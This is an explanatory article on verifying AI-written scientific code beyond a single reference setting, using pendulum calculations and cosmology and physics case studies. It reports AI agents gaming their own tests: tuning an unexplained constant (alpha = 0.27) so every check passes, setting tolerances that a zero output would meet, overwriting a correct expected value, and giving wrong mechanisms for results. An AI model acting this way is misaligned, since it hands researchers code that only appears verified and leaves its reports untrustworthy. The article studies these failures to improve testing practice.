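# Testing AI-written scientific software across its parameter range

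## How numerical code is checked, and how it can be right at only one setting

Researchers use scientific software to calculate results from equations and data, such as how far a bridge bends under a truck, how many people a virus infects by March, or how galaxies cluster. They have mostly written this code themselves, but AI coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for running and revising programs, now write it too. The usual way to check the code, whoever wrote it, is to run it at one or a few settings where a trusted answer exists and compare the results, but a program can pass this check and still be wrong at almost every other setting.

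### Why the right answer is usually missing

Testing a program requires an input, the program's output, and a way to decide whether that output is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. The oracle can be a known answer, an established program that does the same job, or a rule that every correct output obeys. A payroll program has an easy oracle because an accountant can work out one employee's pay by hand. Scientific code often lacks such an easy oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour on a given input.

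*Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviewed 62 studies, 30% of which reported the oracle problem as an obstacle. The problem arises mainly because scientists write software to get answers that nobody has yet. Some calculations are also too long for anyone to repeat by hand, and some models are so uncertain that no single output counts as correct.

Covasim, an epidemic model that informed Covid policy in several countries, has most of these problems. Clark, Prifling and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software*, count 64 input parameters, 27 of which are objects with further parameters inside them. A serious run can take hours, and a new random seed gives a new result. Covasim's tests execute 88% of its code, but many have no oracle. For example, two of the vaccination tests run the model with two different vaccines and plot the results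 for a person to look at.

Developers therefore check code against answers from other sources. A formula worked out on paper is the best source, but formulas tend to exist only for special cases, such as a pendulum with a small swing or a perfect sphere. Another option is a reference implementation, an established program whose output the developer takes as correct. It may lack features of the new program, and Kanewala and Bieman cite work showing that even independently written programs can fail in the same way. Laboratory measurements cost money, and when they disagree with the code, the theory may be wrong rather than the code. Kanewala and Bieman found no empirical study of how well checking against any of these sources catches subtle faults.

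Even when a trusted expected value is available, a test can't require an exact match, because computers round numbers, and two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can differ in the last digits. A test therefore has a tolerance, the largest difference from the expected value that it accepts. The tolerance has to be loose enough for correct code to pass and tight enough for faulty code to fail. Kanewala and Bieman describe an experiment in which tightening the tolerance exposed more faults.

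*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested agents on tasks in finite element analysis, a method that divides a solid into a mesh of small blocks and solves the equations of mechanics over them. One agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna in either OpenHands or a simpler harness, chose a tolerance larger than the displacement it was testing for, so a program that returned zero would have passed. The agent's tests passed, but its solver then failed all six of the benchmark's own checks.

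### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that those equations describe nature well enough. Vogel, Druskat and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science*, use the software engineers' version, in which verification is about building the product right and validation is about building the right product. Oberkampf and Trucano, in *Verification and validation benchmarks*, divide verification into code verification, which checks the program for mistakes, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular computed answer.

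Everything that follows concerns verification, and mostly code verification. Whether a cosmological theory is true, or an epidemic model realistic, is a separate matter.

Confusing the two questions does damage. Vogel and colleagues note that when a materials program predicts a strange property, the scientist may have discovered an interesting material, applied a bad theory, or hit a bug. Comparison with experiment cannot by itself distinguish a bad theory from a bug. Kanewala and Bieman report cases of scientists who believed they had to change the physics in their model and later found that the problem was a small fault in the code.

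### A pendulum program that passes its test

A program's parameter space is the set of all input settings for which it should give correct results. A reference setting is the set of input values at which someone compares the program with known answers; cosmologists call theirs the fiducial point. Even if each of Covasim's 64 parameters could take only two values, there would be 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion, and a reference setting is only one of them.

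A much smaller program is enough to show the danger. Suppose it must return the period of a simple pendulum, the time for one full swing to and fro, to within 0.1%. It takes the length L, the strength of gravity g, and the amplitude α, which is the largest angle the pendulum makes with the vertical. The parameter space includes amplitudes up to 1.5 radians, or about 86 degrees. The programmer uses the textbook small-angle formula,

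T₀ = 2π√(L/g),

and tests it at an amplitude of 0.1 radian. The amplitude does not appear in the formula at all.

The exact period of a pendulum depends on its amplitude, α. In *The AGM Simple Pendulum*, Villarino (2012) derives this period from an integral with no elementary solution and shows how to compute it with a procedure due to Gauss. The procedure starts with the numbers 1 and cos(α/2), then repeatedly replaces them with their average and the square root of their product. The two numbers quickly converge to a common value, M. The exact period is T = T₀/M, where T₀ is the small-angle period, so the small-angle formula underestimates T by the fraction 1 − M.

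At 0.1 radian the starting numbers are 1 and cos 0.05 = 0.998750. After one step both are 0.999375 to six digits, so the formula is 0.0625% low and the program passes.

At 1.5 radians the starting numbers are 1 and cos 0.75 = 0.731689. The first step gives 0.865844 and 0.855388, the second gives 0.860616 and 0.860600, and after the third both are 0.860608. The formula's period is 13.9% too low. For a pendulum one metre long, with g at 9.81 m/s², the program returns 2.01 seconds, but the true period is 2.33 seconds.

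To find where the program starts to fail, it is easier to use the series that Villarino gives for the same ratio:

T/T₀ = 1 + α²/16 + 11α⁴/3072 + …

The formula is 0.1% low when T₀/T = 0.999, so T/T₀ = 1.001001. Keeping only the α² term gives α = √(16 × 0.001001) ≈ 0.1266, and including the α⁴ term lowers this to 0.1265 radian, a little over 7 degrees.

| Amplitude (radians) | M = T₀/T | Formula is low by | Result at 0.1% tolerance |
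|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999375 | 0.06% | pass |
| 0.1265 | 0.999000 | 0.10% | borderline |
| 0.5 | 0.984395 | 1.56% | fail |
| 1.0 | 0.937792 | 6.22% | fail |
| 1.5 | 0.860608 | 13.94% | fail |

The same steps at an amplitude of π/2 give 15.3%, which matches the value in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*.

So the program meets its specification over about 8% of the range of amplitudes, and its one test lies inside that 8%. M depends only on the amplitude, so a thousand more tests with different lengths, on Earth and on the Moon, would all pass if the amplitude stayed at 0.1.

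Whether a test catches the fault also depends on its tolerance. The original test would have caught it with a tolerance of 0.05%, whereas a tolerance of 1% would let the formula pass at amplitudes up to 0.4 radian. An error within the tolerance may still cause problems in practice. Villarino repeats a calculation showing that a grandfather clock that swings through 5 degrees would lose between four and eight minutes a week if its owner set its length by the small-angle formula.

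### Other ways to be right in one place

The pendulum program lacks a term that almost vanishes at the test point. In larger programs, the missing or mistaken term may vanish completely. Hamdi and colleagues describe an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol that wrote a solver for vibrating three-dimensional solids and tested it only on a unit cube lined up with the coordinate axes. The solver passed these tests but failed on a distorted mesh. Finite element programs use a small matrix, the Jacobian, to describe how each block differs from a standard cube. For a cube lined up with the axes, the entries that describe skew are all zero, so code that mishandles them will still give the right answer.

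A programmer who learns that the pendulum result is 0.06% low could also tune a constant, replacing 2π, which is 6.2832, with 6.2871. The program would then match the exact period almost perfectly at 0.1 radian, but it would still be 13.9% low at 1.5 radians. It would also become slightly wrong for very small swings, where the original formula is most accurate. An AI agent did tune a constant to a single cosmology in a galaxy-clustering code.

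Errors can also cancel. Suppose the reference answer uses 9.81 m/s² for gravity and the program uses 9.80. The lower value makes every period 0.05% too long, while the missing amplitude term makes the period at 0.1 radian 0.06% too short. With both mistakes, the program is only 0.01% off at the test point. Correcting gravity alone makes the test result worse, so someone relying on that result may well put the mistake back.

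Tests can also miss an error because they never enter the branch that contains it. A pendulum program might switch to a second formula above half a radian, and a test at 0.1 radians would never reveal a typing error in that formula. Kanewala and Bieman note that scientists regularly use only a limited portion of their software, so errors in the rest can go unnoticed. Writing a test that enters a given branch can be hard when the choice of branch depends on the result of a long calculation.

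### Checks that leave the reference setting

Several methods look for errors of this kind, and the pendulum gives a feel for most of them.

- A parameter sweep runs the program at many settings, on a grid or drawn at random, and checks each result, often against a reference implementation. A single amplitude drawn evenly between 0 and 1.5 radians would expose the pendulum fault about 92% of the time.
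- A limiting-case probe sets a parameter to a boundary value where the right behaviour is known. At zero amplitude the small-angle formula is exact and the probe finds nothing; close to π radians, with the pendulum nearly balanced upside down, the true period grows without limit and the formula still gives two seconds.
- Simulation-based calibration applies to Bayesian samplers, programs that estimate unknown quantities by drawing many plausible values for them. The tester draws true values from the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data, and checks that their ranks among the sampler's draws are uniform.
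- A convergence test refines the grid or time step of an equation solver and measures whether the error shrinks at the rate that theory predicts.
- A metamorphic relation links the outputs of two or more runs, so the tester needs no correct answer for either. Clark and colleagues give the example sin(x) = sin(π − x). For the pendulum, quadrupling the length must double the period, a relation that the faulty program satisfies; a wider swing must also take longer, and there it fails.
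- Property-based testing takes a rule that must hold for all valid inputs and has a tool generate inputs that try to break it.
- A held-out test is one that the author of the code, human or AI, could not see or run while writing it.

Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, points out that unit tests confirm what a program does without proving that incorrect code would fail them. The remedy is to plant an error on purpose, called a seeded fault, such as a flipped "less than" sign, and see whether any test fails. If the amplitude correction is deleted from a correct pendulum program, the test at 0.1 radian still passes, which shows that it does not check the correction.

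### Why agents are exposed to this, and people too

An agent that works until its tests pass gets its feedback from the reference settings. It can close the gap there by deriving the missing term or by changing 6.2832 to 6.2871. Both edits pass the test, and the second is less work. A good model may well write the exact pendulum formula straight away, but on a research problem with no textbook answer, it has a much stronger incentive to keep adjusting the code until the numbers agree.

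AI agents routinely work on scientific code by iterating against reference tests. In the galaxy-clustering project described in *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), the agent resolved 10 of 15 documented issues this way. Code that passes the tests an agent can see may still fail others. In *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on repairs to scientific software, the most successful agent averaged 96.64% on the visible tests but passed every hidden test on only 47.90% of tasks.

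The agent that writes the code often writes its tests too, so the same misunderstanding can affect both. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 submissions that failed independent evaluation, out of 926 that their agents handed in. In 73.1% of these failures, the agent's tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. In 28.5%, the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the code. One agent, using the model Kimi K3, misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to compute its expected results, so the program's results matched them. In another run, Kimi K3 had a correct expected value but replaced it when the program's output disagreed. Language models assigned these labels. The three initial judges gave identical labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest, so the exact percentages are less certain than the individual failures.

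These problems predate AI coding agents. Kanewala and Bieman searched the literature in January 2013 and found scientists who tested their code only on the first problem they had written it for. They also cite a study of several geoscience packages whose results all looked reasonable but differed substantially from one another. Agents have changed the pace, however. Barnes observes that an agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, and that a person may then need days or weeks to become convinced that the code is accurate.

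## A galaxy-clustering code tuned to one cosmology

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The cosmologist Nhat-Minh Nguyen supervised it through 57 sessions over 12 working days. Nguyen's paper about the project, *Physics Is All You Need?*, lists 15 issues, most of which the agent dealt with alone. But the agent also spent 33 sessions on a design that could not work, and near the end it committed (saved to the project's permanent record) a constant that passed all the tests but was tuned to one cosmology and had no basis in the theory.

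### What the program computes

Cosmologists describe clustering with a power spectrum, which gives the strength of clustering at each scale. They label scales by a number k, which is larger for shorter distances. They compare the measured spectrum with predicted ones to work out quantities such as how much matter the universe contains, and a 1% error in the prediction can bias the answer. Linear equations are good enough on the largest scales. At shorter distances a program must add a first round of corrections, called one-loop terms, which CLAX-PT computes. CLAX-PT builds on CLAX, an agent-written solver for the early universe that grew out of the work in Anthropic's *long running Claude*. The reference implementation was CLASS-PT, an established C program. *Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS* (Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory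 behind it.

The trouble came from a faint pattern of wiggles in the power spectrum. Sound waves in the early universe produced it by leaving galaxies slightly more likely to sit about 500 million light-years apart. Large streams of matter have since moved the galaxies, so pairs that started at that distance are now somewhat closer together or further apart, which blurs the pattern (Ivanov and Sibiryakov, 2018, *Infrared Resummation for Biased Tracers in Redshift Space*). Theorists model this blurring by splitting the linear spectrum into a smooth part, P_nw, and a wiggly part, P_w, and multiplying the wiggly part by a damping factor, e^(−k²Σ²), where Σ² measures how far the streams have moved galaxies.

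Astronomers make this worse by the way they measure distance. They infer it from a galaxy's redshift, and the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us changes the redshift too. The blurring is therefore stronger along the line of sight than across it. If μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight (0 across it, 1 along it), Σ² becomes

Σ²_tot(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²]Σ² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)δΣ²,

where f is the rate at which structure grows and δΣ² is a second quantity similar to Σ². Across the line of sight this is just Σ². Along it, the last term vanishes again and the rest comes to (1 + f)²Σ². Nguyen tested at redshift 0.38, where f is about 0.7, so the exponent is about 2.9 times as large along the line of sight. A wiggle that keeps 80% of its height in one direction keeps only 52% in the other.

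CLAX-PT outputs nine spectra. Three are real-space spectra, which leave out the distortion from galaxies' motions. The other six are multipoles, which are averages over angle: a monopole, a quadrupole and a hexadecapole, each for matter and for galaxies. The monopole is an unweighted average, while the quadrupole and hexadecapole are weighted to measure how clustering varies with direction.

### Thirty-three sessions inside the wrong design

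Nguyen had tests written before the code, using CLASS-PT's output as the expected values. The agent starts each session with no memory of the last, so it kept a log of what it had tried. This approach worked well at first. When a test failed, the agent compared intermediate values with the reference until it found where they diverged, then corrected its transcription. It fixed a matrix stored by rows instead of by columns, and removed a stray factor of h³ (h is a measure of how fast the universe expands). After 24 sessions, all three real-space spectra were within 1% of the reference, but the six multipoles were off by 8% to 86%.

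CLASS-PT can compute the multipoles in two ways, and the agent had mapped both in its first sessions. The simpler method damps the wiggles equally in all directions. The other lets the damping depend on angle and also handles a geometric correction. The tests did not need that correction, so the agent sensibly picked the simpler method.

That route averages over angle analytically. If the damping is the same at every angle, it can be factored out of the average, leaving a polynomial in μ whose average is a fixed number that the program can store in a table. If the damping depends on μ, it has to stay inside the average. Without the δΣ² term, the wiggle that keeps 80% of its height across the line of sight and 52% along it keeps 70% on average in a term with no other dependence on direction. It keeps only 62.5% in a term proportional to μ², because more of that term comes from directions near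 the line of sight. Both percentages also change with k. A table of fixed coefficients can't reproduce this, and a change that improves one multipole will tend to make another worse.

The agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, adding angular terms and swapping integration rules. Its log kept it from trying the same thing twice, but every new attempt, though reasonable, stayed within a design that contained no solution. Nguyen suggested, without mentioning any physics, that the whole structure might be wrong. The agent defended its design and went back to the coefficients. It changed course only when Nguyen told it that the damping differs along the line of sight. It then replaced the tables, in a single session, with a program that computes the spectrum at a set of angles, applies the right damping at each, and adds up the results numerically. Errors fell to 1–2%, and four of the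 six multipoles came in under 1% immediately.

Nguyen now recommends calling in a person after five to ten sessions without steady improvement, and estimates that this would have ended the episode at about session 30 instead of session 56.

### The constant 0.27

Two quadrupoles, one for matter and one for galaxies, were still 1–2% off near the scale of the wiggles. The agent traced the discrepancy to the part of the spectrum that comes before the one-loop corrections, the tree-level spectrum:

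P_tree = P_nw + e^(−k²Σ²)(1 + k²Σ²)P_w.

The coefficient of k²Σ² in the bracket is fixed at 1. Chudaykin and colleagues explain that the k²Σ² prevents double counting, because the one-loop terms already contain some of the damping. With x = k²Σ², the damping factor alone is e^(−x) = 1 − x + x²/2 − …, and the one-loop terms already supply the −x. Multiplying by (1 + x) cancels the −x and gives 1 − x²/2 + …, whereas any other coefficient would leave part of the −x in place.

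The agent nevertheless gave this correction an adjustable multiplier, α. Nguyen doesn't print the modified formula, but presumably the bracket became (1 + αk²Σ²). The agent then searched values of α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, which gives the original formula, the two quadrupoles failed. With α = 0, the real-space spectra were off by more than 1%. With α = 0.27, all nine spectra came within 1%, and the agent committed the change with every test passing.

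In the expansion above, α = 0.27 leaves 1 − 0.73x, so the patched program counts nearly three quarters of the first-order damping twice. The patch probably worked because the program needed more damping. The redesign had put angle-dependent damping into the one-loop terms but left the tree-level spectrum with the same damping in all directions, which is too little near the line of sight. Adding damping everywhere made up for that shortfall.

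At the start of the project, Nguyen had written down a rule against fudge factors. If a test failed by even 0.2%, there was a real bug to find, and a multiplier tuned to make the test pass would not get through review. The agent did not report α as a violation, because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. That reading has some basis, since the theory does have free parameters for effects, such as small-scale physics, that nobody can calculate from first principles. But each of those parameters represents an identifiable effect, and astronomers fit them to observed galaxies, whereas the agent fitted α to the output of the reference program. A rule against fitting any number to that output would have been harder to misread.

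The constant stayed in the code for 50 minutes. Its replacement moved the tree-level spectrum inside the loop over angles, so that the angle-dependent damping applied to it too. The change took three lines of code and no tuned parameters, and Nguyen reports that all nine spectra then passed. At the reference cosmology, taken from the Planck satellite's measurements, the largest errors were 0.31% for the real-space spectra, 0.59% for the monopoles and 0.89% for the quadrupoles. The hexadecapole error reached 1.43% of the hexadecapole's largest value, although it averaged 0.37%.

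### What caught it

Nguyen states in the discussion of *Physics Is All You Need?* that tests at several cosmologies did not catch α, although the project included them from the beginning and the abstract lists them among the practices that proved critical. Two other checks did catch it. One was setting α to 0, which raised the real-space errors above 1%. The other was asking the agent what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether it had copied α from CLASS-PT. The agent replied that α corresponded to nothing in the theory and had not been copied.

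Nguyen does not explain why the tests at other cosmologies missed the error. Perhaps the tests did not cover the quadrupoles, nobody ran them on the patched code in those 50 minutes, or the error at the other cosmologies was within the tolerance.

The last possibility remains open because nobody seems to have measured the error. Nguyen writes that the patched code would give wrong predictions at any other cosmology, but reports no error figure for one. The published accuracy table covers the final code at the reference cosmology and one redshift. Nguyen is right that a constant that corresponds to nothing in the theory has no reason to stay correct when the physics changes, but that doesn't establish how large the error would be. In standard cosmology, going from redshift 0.38 to redshift 1 raises f from about 0.71 to 0.87, which increases the missing damping, but it also cuts Σ² by nearly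 half, which reduces it. The error might be 1.1% or 5%, and someone would have to run the code to find out.

That would have taken little compute, since CLASS-PT takes about 0.3 seconds per cosmology. One could also repeat the search for α at a second redshift. The constant would be worth investigating if the best value were still 0.27, but a different value would show that it was calibrated to the test data.

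A 1% tolerance at this step is also either rather loose or rather strict, depending on its purpose. *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum* (Kobayashi and Akitsu, 2026) presents an independent program for the same theory. The program's one-loop terms agree with direct numerical integration to about 0.01%, but with the blurring included, its spectra differ from CLASS-PT's by about 1%. Kobayashi and Akitsu think the treatment of the wiggles could explain this difference, because there is no unique way to split a spectrum into smooth and wiggly parts, and two reasonable methods in their own program give results that differ by about 1%. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026) similarly attributes significant deviations, at fixed parameters, to approximate treatments of the blurring.

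So two correct programs can disagree by as much as the error the agent was trying to remove. Nguyen was right to expect better agreement from CLAX-PT, because it followed CLASS-PT's algorithm closely. But if an agent were writing an independent program, a 1% test at this point could fail even if neither program had a bug, and the agent would then be under pressure to invent an α.

### Setting a constant to its limit

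Nguyen's α = 0 test is a limiting-case probe applied to a constant inside the code, and Nguyen proposes making it a compulsory step before every commit. An automated version would go roughly like this:

1. List the tuned constants in the code, including any number that the agent has just introduced.
2. Set each one in turn to a boundary value, usually 0 or 1, and rerun the comparison with the reference.
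3. For every constant that affects the result, require a derivation or a matching quantity in the reference program.
4. Reject any constant that has neither.

The third step matters most. A failure at α = 0 shows that the program depends on α, but a program also depends on its legitimate constants, and setting 2π to zero in the pendulum formula would break that too. The probe at α = 1 is more informative because the theory requires that value. The quadrupoles failed there, so the fault had to be somewhere else. A supervisor can use an automated probe to find which numbers need explaining, but someone, or perhaps a second agent, still has to check the explanation.

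Setting a coefficient to zero is a way of deliberately breaking the code, and Barnes points out that deliberately broken code can still produce the expected output. The tests may be too weak to detect the missing term, or the term may make no difference. Barnes still considers it promising to have an agent generate such faults, since it can read a large program quickly and find where they would be useful.

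This kind of probe can only examine constants that are in the code. The small-angle pendulum program had no amplitude term, so there was no coefficient to set to zero. *Aether.jl* (2026) describes a similar case in a gas-dynamics code that agents built over 60 sessions in about two months. An agent adapted a published solver designed to stay accurate in flows much slower than sound. Its version left out a pressure term, and the omission cancelled the correction for slow flow, but the code still passed the standard shock tests. The probe would also have missed the problem on which CLAX-PT lost 33 sessions, because every coefficient in those tables had a legitimate derivation for the case of equal damping in all directions.

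Tests that vary physical inputs can also miss errors. Setting the growth rate f to zero in CLAX-PT, for example, would remove the galaxy motions that distort the map, so the quadrupoles should vanish and the monopoles should equal the real-space spectra. This is a good test that needs no reference program, but it would have missed the faulty damping, because at f = 0 the damping really is the same in every direction and α would have affected the monopole and the real-space spectrum alike. Raising f in steps and comparing with CLASS-PT would have been more useful, because an error that grows with f points to the terms that contain f.

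### Would a better model have noticed?

Nguyen concludes that whether the code was trustworthy depended more on the design of the supervision than on the capability of the model, and that the abilities the agent lacked are "not obviously addressed by scaling alone". The best evidence for this is the failed prompt, which directly suggested that the agent reconsider its design. The agent already had the right branch of CLASS-PT in its notes but still did not look there, so more information would not obviously have helped.

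But the project can't show whether the agent's ability or the form of supervision mattered more, because nobody gave the same task to a stronger or weaker agent or supervised it differently. The agent's failures also look narrow. It redesigned the program in one session once it was told about the angle-dependent damping, and it answered correctly when Nguyen asked where α came from. A model that checked this without being asked would have avoided the second mistake. I see no strong reason to think that better models won't do so, and Nguyen leaves this open. Researchers could also build the check into the workflow instead of waiting for a better model.

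The study has other limits, most of which Nguyen lists. It covers one project, one supervisor and one kind of agent, in a single field. Nguyen intervened only when the agent was stuck, so there was little chance to observe a bad intervention. The log does not record who proposed each fix and the session transcripts no longer exist, so the attributions rest partly on Nguyen's memory and the computing cost cannot be recovered. In the headline count, Nguyen credits the agent with resolving 10 of the 15 issues alone, but the detailed table reaches 10 only by including the introduction of α = 0.27, so 9 would be fairer.

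### Right-looking results for the wrong reason

The CLAX-PT agent offered no physical explanation for its constant. Agents can also offer wrong explanations, and Eulig (2026), in *Position*, looked for these in 28 runs of a smaller task. The agents had access to a simulation of a muon or an electron flying through ice past a light detector, built with Geant4, a standard toolkit for tracking particles through matter. They had to find out whether the two particles can be told apart by when their photons arrive at the detector.

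One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one. Muons have the larger share at distances of 10 and 20 metres. At 25 metres only about four photons arrive per event, and a single run has too little data to tell whether muons still have the larger share. When the prompt left the choice of measure open, three of five agents computed a similar-sounding measure, the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time span.

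| Measure | Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share within 1 nanosecond | 10 m | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Share in first 20–25% of the time span | 10 m | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Share in first 20–25% of the time span | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The second measure separates the particles well at 10 metres, but electrons score higher than muons. All three agents concluded from this that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light, but their own data show the opposite. An electron at that distance produces about eight times as many photons as a muon. With so many photons, a few are likely to arrive very late, which lengthens the time span so much that its first quarter contains most of the burst. The measure largely reflected the number of photons, and the difference disappears at 25 metres, where the numbers are similar.

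Eulig calls this pattern "correct answer, wrong mechanism" and counts it in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. The conference's abstract for *Position* gives 4 of 8 for Gemini. The final version classes one Gemini run as an ordinary failure because its claimed result did not hold up even at the distance the model had chosen. This presumably explains the difference.

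Eulig's choice of prompt affected the results, but not consistently. A five-step procedure that made the agents challenge their own conclusions eliminated the problem in all five Claude runs but in neither of the two Gemini runs. Another version of the prompt included a false hint about which particle has the larger early share. All five Claude agents tested and rejected it. One of them then chose the overall spread of arrival times as its measure and claimed that geometry spreads muon light over 10–15 nanoseconds, but its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons.

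Eulig's remedy is to test an explanation in an adjacent regime, a nearby setting that the agent did not use to arrive at it. Someone turns the explanation into a prediction, such as "muons will have the larger spread at 10 metres", and checks it against existing data or one extra simulation run. This flagged four of the seven cases. Eulig flagged the other three by recomputing the one-nanosecond measure, which requires already knowing a measure that works. Eulig designed both checks after labelling the runs, so catching all seven cases is weak evidence of how well the checks would work on new runs.

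One of the four flags also looks doubtful. A Gemini agent claimed that muon light has the wider spread, but its own 50-event run at 25 metres showed the reverse, with 8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons. When Eulig pooled many runs, muons had the wider spread. The agent can still be faulted for disregarding its own numbers, but the contradiction was partly noise, and a check in an adjacent regime needs enough data to rule that out. The study also used only one simulated detector and had one person label the runs. Eulig claims only that the failure exists and doesn't estimate how common it is.

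Eulig proposes that benchmarks include a setting where a plausible measure is known to reverse or stop working, and score agents on whether they find that boundary before being told. An agent would then lose marks for a claim that holds only in the settings it tested. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) describes a related experiment in which an agent had to discover the laws of simulated worlds. In one run it submitted a law that disagreed with its own observations by 3.7 standard deviations. The experimenters then gave the agent a panel of readings, including one that showed where it had not yet looked. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent's error in predicting trajectories was ninety times smaller with the panel than without it, though this compares only one run of each.

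## Comparing with a trusted program at many sampled settings

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote CLAX, the solver that CLAX-PT builds on, from scratch over a few days with little steering. CLAX predicts the pattern of hot and cold spots in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. It is also differentiable, so it can calculate how each prediction shifts when an input changes, which makes fitting a theory to data much faster.

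The agent checked its work against CLASS, with a target of 0.1% agreement. Mishra-Sharma chose that target because CLASS and CAMB, the two standard programs for this job, typically agree to about 0.1%. The finished code, CLAX, reached only the looser standard of "sub-percent agreement". For part of the project the agent tested at only one set of cosmological parameters, which Mishra-Sharma writes drastically reduced the chances of catching bugs. Mishra-Sharma concedes that CLAX doesn't match CLASS acceptably in every regime, but doesn't name the regimes or give the size of the errors.

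A user with an unusual cosmology therefore can't tell whether CLAX is reliable for it. *ABCMB* (2026) presents another differentiable solver and reports accuracy comparable to CLASS's over a wide range of settings, including massive neutrinos. To claim the same for CLAX, someone would have to run it and CLASS at many cosmologies and compare the results.

Agents could run these comparisons themselves. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier version of the same tutorial, lists validation sweeps among the jobs that agents handle well and researchers put off out of boredom. Both versions suggest telling the agent to continue until it reaches 0.1% accuracy "across the entire parameter range", and sending it back up to 20 times until it says the job is done. But an agent can say that after testing only one cosmology, so the instruction needs to specify a sweep.

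### How many settings to try

Suppose a program is wrong over a fraction f of its parameter space. A setting drawn at random misses the faulty region with probability 1 − f, and n independent settings all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them hits is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), rounded up. The table also shows how long the runs would take in total if each took 0.3 seconds, as with CLASS-PT, or an hour, which is realistic for a large simulation.

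| Faulty fraction of the parameter space | Settings for a 95% chance of a hit | Time at 0.3 seconds per run | Time at 1 hour per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1.5 seconds | 5 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 9 seconds | 29 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 90 seconds | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 minutes | 125 days |

The same formula can be used to bound the faulty fraction f when n random settings all pass. The largest f that would still have a 5% chance of going unnoticed is the solution of (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so f is about 3/n. If 300 random settings all pass, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails at no more than about 1% of settings.

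That bound holds only if the settings are new to the code. If an agent runs 300 settings, sees 12 failures and edits the program until all 300 pass, those settings have become reference settings, and passing them is much weaker evidence about the rest of the space. The tester then needs to draw 300 new ones. A sensible approach is to let the agent debug on one sample and hide the random seed for the final sample from it.

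For the small-angle pendulum program, f is about 92%, so tests at two random amplitudes would both miss the fault less than 1% of the time. A programmer who saw the failures might then add the next term of the series and return T₀(1 + α²/16), which is accurate to within 0.1% up to 0.727 radian. This version passes the original test at 0.1 radian and would pass another at 0.5, but it still fails over 52% of the range. Tests at five new random amplitudes would all miss the remaining fault 2.7% of the time.

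The tester needs many more runs when a fault depends on several inputs at once. Suppose a program goes wrong only when each of d inputs lies in the top tenth of its range. Then f is 10⁻ᵈ. The tester needs 2,995 runs with three inputs and about three million with six, which is the number of parameters in the standard cosmological model. Three million runs would take more than ten days at the speed of CLASS-PT. Kobayashi and Akitsu report that their program needs only about a millisecond per spectrum on a graphics processor, but a faster new program doesn't help much, because the reference still has to run at every new setting.

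### Where to put them

Before sampling, the tester has to choose a range for each input and how to spread the samples over it. The spread matters a lot for inputs that span several powers of ten. In *spectroxide*, Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026) present a program, written by Claude Code, that calculates how a release of energy in the early universe would distort the spectrum of the microwave background. The program covers redshifts up to about 5 million, and the distortion takes a different form for releases below a redshift of about 10,000. If the samples were spread evenly over the whole range, only 0.2% would fall below 10,000, and a sweep of 299 settings would have a 45% chance of including even one. Spreading the samples evenly in the logarithm of the redshift solves this problem.

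Random settings test more values of each parameter than a regular grid with the same number of runs. For the pendulum program, a grid of ten lengths, ten strengths of gravity and ten evenly spaced amplitudes from 0 to 1.5 radians has 1,000 settings but only ten different amplitudes, including 1.0 and the next value up, 1.167. If a typing error affected only amplitudes between 1.02 and 1.07, none of the 1,000 runs would reveal it. A thousand random settings would include about 33 in that band.

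Latin hypercube sampling improves on plain random draws. To place n points, it divides each input's range into n equal strips and places exactly one point in each strip. With 60 points, the amplitude strips are 0.025 radian wide, so a faulty band 0.05 radian wide must contain at least one whole strip, and the sweep is certain to hit it. Sixty independent draws would hit it 87% of the time. The guarantee covers only faults that depend on a single input. For a fault in a corner of the parameter space, the method is little better than random draws.

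A Sobol sequence is a list of points that fills the space evenly, with later points going into the gaps between earlier ones, so it suits a tester who doesn't know in advance how many runs will be possible. The 3/n bound assumes independent draws, so it doesn't strictly apply to Latin hypercube or Sobol points. A tester could use these points to look for faults and a plain random sample to support the final claim.

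None of these methods reliably samples the boundary values. A random draw will almost never give a neutrino mass of exactly zero, yet a program may well treat zero as a special case. The tester should add such values by hand, along with the corners, where every input is at one end of its range. The pendulum has 8 corners and a six-parameter cosmology has 64, so testing them all adds few runs.

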